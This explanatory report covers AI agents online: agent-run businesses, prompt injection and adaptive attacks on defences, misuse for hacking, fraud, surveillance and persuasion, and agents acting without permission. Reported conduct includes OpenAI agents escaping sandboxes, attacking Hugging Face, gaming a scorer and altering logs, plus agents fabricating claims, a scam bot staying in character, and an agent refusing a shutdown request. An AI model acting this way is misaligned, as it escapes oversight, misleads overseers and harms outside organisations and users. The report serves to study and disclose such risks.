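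Fortune tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, by having about 25 journalists ask it to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. The supplies barely arrived in time. Petersson said that the agent handles a single task very well but struggles with a hundred at once. That is a problem for serving thousands of customers with one agent, although an operator can divide the requests among several copies.

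### The AI Village's open-ended goals

Each agent in the AI Village has its own computer, full internet access, a Google account and access to a shared chat channel. From April to December 2025, the organisers ran 19 models on 16 goals. With people helping in the chat, agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After the organisers closed the chat to outsiders, agents attracted 98 subscribers to a newsletter in a week and recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, although it had no control group and so couldn't have shown much.

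The organisers repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with more capable models and no people in the chat, but it raised only $510, according to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026). They mainly blame a loss of interest among human viewers, who had been the main donors. The agents built better websites and made a promotional video, but did much of their promotion on sites where the readers were other agents. On one of these sites, a single agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Agents can publish almost without limit but can't make people notice what they publish, and the seller of a cargo-bike report would face the same problem.

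Agents running on Anthropic's models tried to send about 300 emails promoting an online game and a tool for finding welfare benefits. Most contained made-up claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had also made up many of the addresses. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

Tekofsky's team later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. They found 64 cases (about 0.06%) in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. This count excludes false claims that an agent made without first stating that intention, so it is a poor measure of how often the agents' messages were untrue.

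False information also spread between agents. One running on OpenAI's o3 model referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist, and the others spent more than eight hours on it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that such errors grow because other agents write the mistake down and base later decisions on it. In a market report, one invented sales figure could reach the summary, the charts and the sales emails before anyone checked it.

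The strongest sceptical reading of these experiments is Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025), which argued in the summer of 2025 that truly independent agents seemed further away than they had 16 months earlier. In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong places, and it blamed the software. Later models have weakened that part of the case. Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for an online museum in the time Sonnet 3.7 took to make eight. The criticism of agents' judgement has held up better, as the example of the café's gloves shows.

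Tekofsky says the results prove that certain behaviour can happen but don't measure how often it does. The project runs only one copy of each model, and that copy's accumulated memories affect what it does. The agents also don't always work alone. AI Digest, which runs the project, says that when it asked for another real-world event in 2026, it put an experienced human organiser on call from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.

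### What still stops agents

Legal status is the firmest barrier. An agent can't own a company, sign a lease or employ anyone, so a person or a company has to take responsibility. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease for Andon Market, and Andon Labs formally employs the staff. In August 2026 the agent decided to dismiss a clerk, as Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. It could do so only because Andon Labs had agreed to let it. This barrier isn't weakening, but it does little to limit an agent whose operator is willing to sign contracts and employ people on its behalf.

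Identity checks by banks, phone companies and payment services similarly require a real person or registered business, so an agent with no sponsor would struggle to sell even one copy of the cargo-bike report. These checks are quickly becoming less of an obstacle for agents with a sponsor. At the end of 2025, Claudius still had to ask a person to make each purchase. A few months later, Luna had a company credit card. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, phone, banking and a browser, though so far it is only a research preview with a waiting list.

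Luna sometimes struggled with permits and needed help from the founders, while the Stockholm agent obtained its permits for outdoor seating. Two businesses in different countries are too few to show a trend.

Bot detection still works against some agents. Reddit banned the AI Village's o1 agent in 2025, and in 2026 Gemini 3.1 tried to post on two discussion sites, but its writing didn't pass as human. Detection doesn't stop a message sent from a customer's legitimate account, however. Sites built for agents are also appearing, and schemes that let agents identify themselves could allow ordinary sites to admit some agents but not others.

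An agent with money can hire people to do physical work, so the need for physical presence is now more a serious expense than a strict limit. Andon Market, for example, needs clerks, and Petersson joked that nobody has yet found a coffee maker that software can control. A business that delivers only files, such as the consultant's report, avoids most of this expense.

### Prompt injection

A connected agent also reads text from people who may want to misuse it. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text the agent will read. For example, a cargo bike manufacturer could hide an instruction on its website for AI agents to rank its bike first. The attack is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the web page in the same stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions have authority.

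The damage depends on the agent's access. If the agent can only read, the consultant gets a biased report. If it can send email, it might email the consultant's customer list to the attacker. If it can make payments, it might buy something the consultant didn't want.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 prompt injection cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 11.2% with them. Three months later, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported a success rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, which Anthropic said was still a meaningful risk. The two tests were different, so the results don't show exactly how much the defences improved.

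A low attack success rate may also reflect weak attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A developer's test therefore measures the success rate of only the attacks the developer tried, and a determined attacker will keep looking for others.

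Even if the true success rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 1% rate could also mean that one attack text in a hundred works almost every time. That would be worse for anyone running many copies of a model, because an attacker who found the right text could use it on all of them.

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and use filters to look for them. Operators can also limit what a successful attack achieves. The programmer Simon Willison warns against letting one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The consultant could have one agent read the web and another, which never sees raw web pages, handle the customer list. The second agent would still need to treat the first one's notes as untrusted, since planted text can survive in a summary.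 Requiring a person to approve each payment adds protection but takes up the reviewer's time.

Agents are also vulnerable to people who lie to them. When Anthropic lent Claudius to The Wall Street Journal, reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock. Vendo did better in Fortune's 2026 test. An editor used AI to forge a letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff and presented a request as official, and Vendo rejected it. One failed forgery is weak evidence, but the same kind of claim had fooled Claudius.

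A Fortune employee also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. Refusing may be the right response to a customer, but an agent should obey the same order from its operator. An agent that resists strangers is therefore safe only if it can reliably tell who is giving the order.

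## How could people misuse large numbers of online agents?

People could use large numbers of agents to commit crimes that once took many skilled workers, such as hacking, fraud and mass surveillance. In some cases, one operator has already used agents to do the work of a team. Biological weapons are a partial exception so far, because making one takes laboratory work that an agent can't do through a computer.

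### Why cheap labour matters

Carlini (2025) argues in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that AI doesn't have to be brilliant to do great harm, because the cost of human work limits many crimes. His main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches one victim and writes a message that seems to come from someone the victim trusts. The research can take a person hours or days, so it pays only against valuable targets. Most people instead receive crude mass emails, which are easier to recognise.

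A fraud is worth attempting when *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the victim pays, *V* is the amount and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a fraudster wants to send the shop owner a false invoice that names the right printer and the right number of catalogues. To use invented numbers, if the research costs $200 and 2% of victims pay, the invoice has to be for more than $10,000. If an agent does the research for $2, anything over $100 is enough, and almost every small business becomes a worthwhile target. Cheaper labour would therefore change who the victims are as well as how many there are.

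Cheap expert agents could also allow people to commit crimes they lack the skill for. Amodei argues that the ability and the wish to kill on a large scale rarely occur in the same person. Someone with the training to release a plague usually has a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner usually lacks the training. An expert agent would remove that protection by supplying the skill the loner lacks.

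Human workers can also refuse orders or talk to the press, and Carlini thinks governments will no longer face this check once a model does the spying. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the models sometimes do, so Carlini's claim that a model will never refuse is too strong. But a government that runs its own model can train it differently.

The argument holds only for crimes limited mainly by labour. If a crime also needs rare materials, physical work or the victim's attention, cheaper labour may not help the criminal much.

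### Cyber attacks

The best-known case is a September 2025 spying campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

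Human operators chose the targets, and AI agents explored the networks, looked for weaknesses and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the start of an attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. If each attack needed ten minutes of an operator's time every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 attacks at once.

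Outside security researchers doubted that the campaign was as automated as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic did not explain how it measured Claude's share of the work, name any victims, or publish technical traces that other investigators could look for. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check every result, which would reduce the number of attacks one person could supervise. The campaign is good evidence that agents can carry out most steps of a real attack, but the 80–90% figure is only one company's estimate.

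Independent tests support the broader claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

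By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The ability was therefore no longer confined to one company's models, though with so few attempts, chance could explain Mythos's rise from three to six. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. CyberScoop reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to Mythos through an Anthropic programme, reached similar conclusions in its own tests.

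A 30% success rate is more useful to an attacker than to someone buying a catalogue, because the buyer has to check every attempt and discard most of them, while the attacker can move on to another target. At that rate, five independent attempts succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attacks would probably succeed less often. The networks used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are small, and the agent starts with access already gained. AISI notes that nobody is defending the networks and that there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

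Reports of real attacks suggest that other groups now work the way GTG-1002 did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. In another, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation, run partly by Chinese undergraduates, that found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

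Anthropic concludes that a sophisticated attack is no longer evidence of a sophisticated attacker. But it chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show what most criminals can do. A separate Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 found that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise agents and tools rather than for their technical skill. This suggests that attackers still need a skill, but one that may be easier to learn or download.

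The labour argument predicts a growing number of ordinary break-ins, many of them at organisations that were previously not worth the effort. Epoch AI examines an objection from sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden disaster, but it counts for less against the labour argument.

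### Fraud

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean scheme in which operatives used AI to help them hold remote jobs under false pretences. Operatives in such a scheme have to pass an interview and then do the job well enough to keep it. With AI help, less skilled operatives could do both, and skilled ones could hold several jobs at once.

Low scores on the Remote Labor Index are weak evidence that employers are safe from this fraud, because they count only projects that an agent finishes alone. An operative can correct the agent's work before handing it in, as many honest employees do. The employer may even be satisfied with the result, so checking the work won't reveal the fraud, and checking the worker's identity would be more useful.

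Agents can run scams that depend on conversation with many people at once. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and charged users to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users.

Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours would produce 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to match that. About a quarter of the profiles still belonged to real workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the app was genuine. As video generation improves, similar operations may need fewer of these workers.

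Claude's safeguards did little to stop the scam because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed no sign of the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

Anthropic does not estimate the users' losses. A provider also sees only the fraud committed with its own models, so cases like this show how large one operation can become but do not measure how much AI has increased fraud overall.

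### Surveillance

Governments can already record much of what people say and do, but they have needed large staffs to make sense of it. Anthropic's 2026 report suggests that AI is reducing this need. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. In a case from China, one operator used Claude in place of a team of analysts to compile files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures across Asia.

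Claude refused some of this work, but inconsistently. It turned down one request for a report on suppressing unrest, then helped the same user after further prompting. The result named ten private citizens for the police to control. Safeguards were also less effective against requests for software than against requests to profile people, since much surveillance software looks like any other database project.

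### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether AI could change people's minds better than skilled humans. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AISI funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. They did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

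| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

To give the debaters a strong chance, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, the debaters also practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place.

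Speed explains most of AI's lead in persuasion over coached debaters. AI wrote 294 words per reply and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

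Even the restricted AI would be useful to a propagandist. It was as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and an operator could run thousands of copies, whereas the researchers recruited only 56 such debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

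Most of the effect on opinions had worn off by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might make the effects last longer, but the researchers did not test this.

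The participants were also paid to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A political campaign would have to get that time from people who have other things to do. That can be hard, as it was for the agents in the AI Village, which posted a great deal but attracted few human readers. The main limit on mass persuasion is probably the audience's attention, which cheap labour can't increase. The danger is greater where people talk to a chatbot every day, because whoever controls that chatbot already has their attention.

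### Why biology is different so far

An agent can explain a laboratory method, but someone still has to carry it out. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps with this in a randomised trial of 153 novices. Of those who had AI models to help them, 5.2% completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The novices apparently needed practical skill as well as instructions.

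These percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. With numbers this small, the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the chance of success. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling that chance in several relevant areas, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026. Anthropic used to say its models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but says it can no longer give that assurance.

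The five biology cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. Their research could have served either medicine or weapons. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous virus. Filters on the stronger models left only the weakest ones available, and Anthropic judged the help these gave to be mainly clerical. Another user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. In these cases, AI saved time on desk work for people who already had training and probably a laboratory. They were nearly the opposite of the disturbed loner Amodei fears, but a state weapons programme would benefit from the same time savings.

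Amodei accepts that few people may want to attempt a biological attack, which could take months of patience and might infect the attacker. He doesn't expect one immediately after such attacks become widely possible, but he worries that, over several years, at least one of millions of users could carry one out. A single engineered epidemic could kill millions, whereas a successful hack may do only limited damage.

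### Do defenders get the same help?

Defenders can use agents too. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the evidence from the GTG-1002 campaign, and a software company can have agents search its code for flaws before attackers do. Amodei thinks defence has a better chance of keeping up with attacks in cyber security than in biology, where a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment have to be organised for millions of people.

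Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's argument that security is becoming a spending contest. In AISI's tests, Mythos got further when it could use more tokens. If that continues, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The defender has some advantages, since it can examine private code and one fix can protect every user of a program, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Large software companies can probably afford the contest, but a small firm with its own neglected website probably can't.

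Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Suppose agents find 300 flaws a month and a company can write, test and install fixes for 100. The backlog grows by 200 a month, and would grow faster if the agents found more flaws. Agents can write many of the fixes, but a hospital can't always restart its equipment to install them, and some old devices will never receive an update. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who try to exploit newly fixed flaws before everyone has installed the update.

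Agents can also make detection less effective. Security products often recognise malicious software by known features, so attackers used to have to rebuild their software once it was detected, which was slow and expensive. The Russian-linked group had agents rebuild its software whenever a product detected it. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, who would do better to watch for suspicious behaviour than for known files.

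Policing depends even more on people and institutions. Agents can sort evidence and trace payments, but they can't make a foreign government arrest anyone, and courts don't work faster when they have more cases. Providers can close accounts quickly, but this may not achieve much. After Anthropic banned a reseller's accounts in one of its biology cases, the operator returned within days.

Agents can help protect ordinary people from simpler frauds. The shop owner's agent could compare an invoice with the original order and contact the printer at a known address, which would expose the forgery for a few cents. Persuasion is harder to defend against, because there may be no single fact to check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that coaching did not bring debaters up to AI's level, and their participants were poor judges of accuracy. A personal agent that checked claims during a conversation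 might help, if people trusted it and it was right.

### What safeguards can't prevent

A developer's safeguards work only on models the developer controls. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where there is no account to ban. They can also train it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. How much safeguards protect against misuse therefore depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones.

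Open-weight models trail the best models by about four months on Epoch AI's measure, though the lag may be longer for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, got as far in the hacking test "The Last Ones" as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. A developer that blocks a dangerous ability, or offers it only to vetted users, therefore probably delays wide access by some months rather than preventing it. The delay can be longer for criminals who can't afford the machines that the largest open-weight models need, although people can also rent them.

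A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Automatic updates can reach most of a browser's users in that time, so developers who find its flaws first can fix them before an unrestricted model finds them. The delay helps little with factories that replace their control systems every 15 years or with biological threats that have no vaccine.

Some users already combine closed and open models. Mali's surveillance system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further development with Claude but did not switch the system off. In one of the biology cases, the reseller's platform used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. A closed model's safeguards therefore do little to stop users who can switch to a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

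Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may shorten the lag. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a campaign by Alibaba to copy Claude's reasoning for its Qwen models. It also reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either, and that the original's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and outsiders can't easily check the attribution. But whoever does the copying, a model that learns only from another's useful answers doesn't acquire the training and surrounding filters that make the original refuse harmful requests.

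## What have AI agents done online without permission?

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies' systems, probed government websites and copied private data, although nobody had told them to. Almost all the known cases happened while developers or researchers were training or testing the agents, and most of the cases involved OpenAI's agents. In the largest case, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

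### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

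To measure what its models could do, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July without the filters that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to contact one another and get online.

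Many of the agents that first looked for a way around the test had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30–40% of tasks the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag, and OpenAI had not removed those tasks. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with such a task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

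The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an AI model would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this checker. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

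One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some agents agreed to ruin their own chances on the test to gather information for the group. In one case, an agent could go ahead with a risky experiment only if it accepted "permadeath".

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the scorer:

- On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them.
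- Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release data that should have stayed private, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack.
- At about 16:00 UTC that day, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems, and others spread through them.
- At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was.
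- On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and used accounts or machines belonging to customers of two other services. The Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026) reports that California, which sued OpenAI in November, counts about 17,600 attack actions and alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences.

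### Why the agents joined in

METR used AI models to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
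| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents mainly wanted the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or earlier records. Nothing in the table suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. But two-thirds also wanted infrastructure or credentials that the group could use, which goes further than looking up an answer.

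Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, but one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it regarded this as manipulating a person. No agent warned a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

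At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations METR found were small tests. The agents wrote about deceiving the scorer and getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. This is not very reassuring, because a false record misleads anyone who relies on it, whoever the agent meant to deceive.

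### What METR could not examine

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The team did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how agents later broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's data themselves, though OpenAI gave them more transcripts when they asked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

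The transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and could not rule out that it had lied. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from OpenAI's stored files, but the figures on motive are less reliable because METR did not have time to check the model's classifications in detail.

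### How OpenAI missed the attack

OpenAI had more than two months of warnings. On 8 May, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach, and tried to break through its network limits. By 26 May, other agents had broken through theirs, and an OpenAI team had seen some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

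On 4 July, the agents generated so much traffic that they crashed an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline the next day, found that an intruder had gained administrator access, and fixed the flaws it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for security incidents had not understood that agents were exchanging messages or why this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

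Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents had by then gained control of a cluster of machines. On 20 July, OpenAI connected this with the attack on Hugging Face. The alert came eleven days after the agents first gained access to the internet.

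OpenAI's staff then stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, the staff had shut down the research model and closely related models, except for one little-used version that they found and shut down on 29 July.

### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI detected its next major case much faster but was slow to stop it. In a training run on 20 September, an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a few biographical clues, using only stored web pages. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network limits and sent at least 20 queries to another company's public chatbot. In one query, it asked for the capital of France, apparently to check that the connection worked.

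The monitoring system raised its most serious alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got an answer from outside, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI又停训了* (机器之心, 2026). A person acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The automatic stop then failed, and staff were confused about whether the run had ended. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

This run caused no known serious harm, but a delay of that length could matter a great deal if agents were more capable or more numerous. In July, agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face unit to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

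Monitoring also had gaps, despite the quick alert. The system had rated some earlier attempts too low, and another monitoring tool didn't cover this training environment. In its incident report, OpenAI admitted that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). OpenAI also said that training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, which can discourage the model from repeating it but can't undo what the agent has already done on the internet.

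OpenAI paused work in which its most capable models use tools. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

### Other cases at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed further cases from September to November:

- In September, it said that its models had disrupted an Australian government website earlier in the year. On 25 September, it added that agents in training and tests had accessed the sites of several US government bodies, among them the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*).
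- On 16 October, it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.
- In early November, it described a research model that got around its sandbox's restrictions while trying to reach the internet, and another that left fake notes to mislead AI graders (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*).
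- On 18 November, it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, but isn't sure.

The total is probably much higher. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI identified at least 80 cases in which its agents exceeded their limits. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, and some cases involved employees' personal data. OpenAI disputes the accusations and objects that the state has singled it out for an industry-wide problem.

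Agents also take unsanctioned actions in everyday work, though these are usually less dramatic. OpenAI describes an internal agent that noticed a missing resource and began exploring other machines. It tried without good reason to access some that belonged to other employees, but failed. OpenAI rated the incident low severity.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Agents from Anthropic and Meta also escaped test environments and reached outside organisations' systems in July and August, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). Cross counts five known cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hindustan Times also lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models were involved in breaches.

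A better-documented case outside Google apparently involved one of its models. In October, the research firm Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems that supposedly came from FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI. The agents had repeated instructions never to stop or give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private test records. Some posed as Epoch AI staff.

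Epoch AI noticed and gave the agents a channel for sending messages to its employees. In three hours, it recorded 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up, 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to open the test records, according to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) on the Russian site andreyex.ru. Each agent made about five requests a minute. When Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

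Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The case is also a poor guide to normal behaviour, because the instructions forbade the agent to give up, which few employers would do. It does show that an operator can cause an agent to attack outsiders without asking it to.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The agents had open internet access and were trying to break into a simulated network. In one case, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

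OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions. In one, it registered accounts with outside services and used a login token that another company's agent had left exposed. Nobody had told the agents exactly what they could and couldn't do online, and AISI considers this a possible cause.

The 8% figure comes from only 122 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 14%. The larger problem is that people may read 8% as the rate at which agents misbehave in general. AISI gave the agents a hacking task, open internet access and vague limits, all of which make an unsanctioned action more likely. An agent laying out the shop owner's catalogue would have less reason to break into anything.

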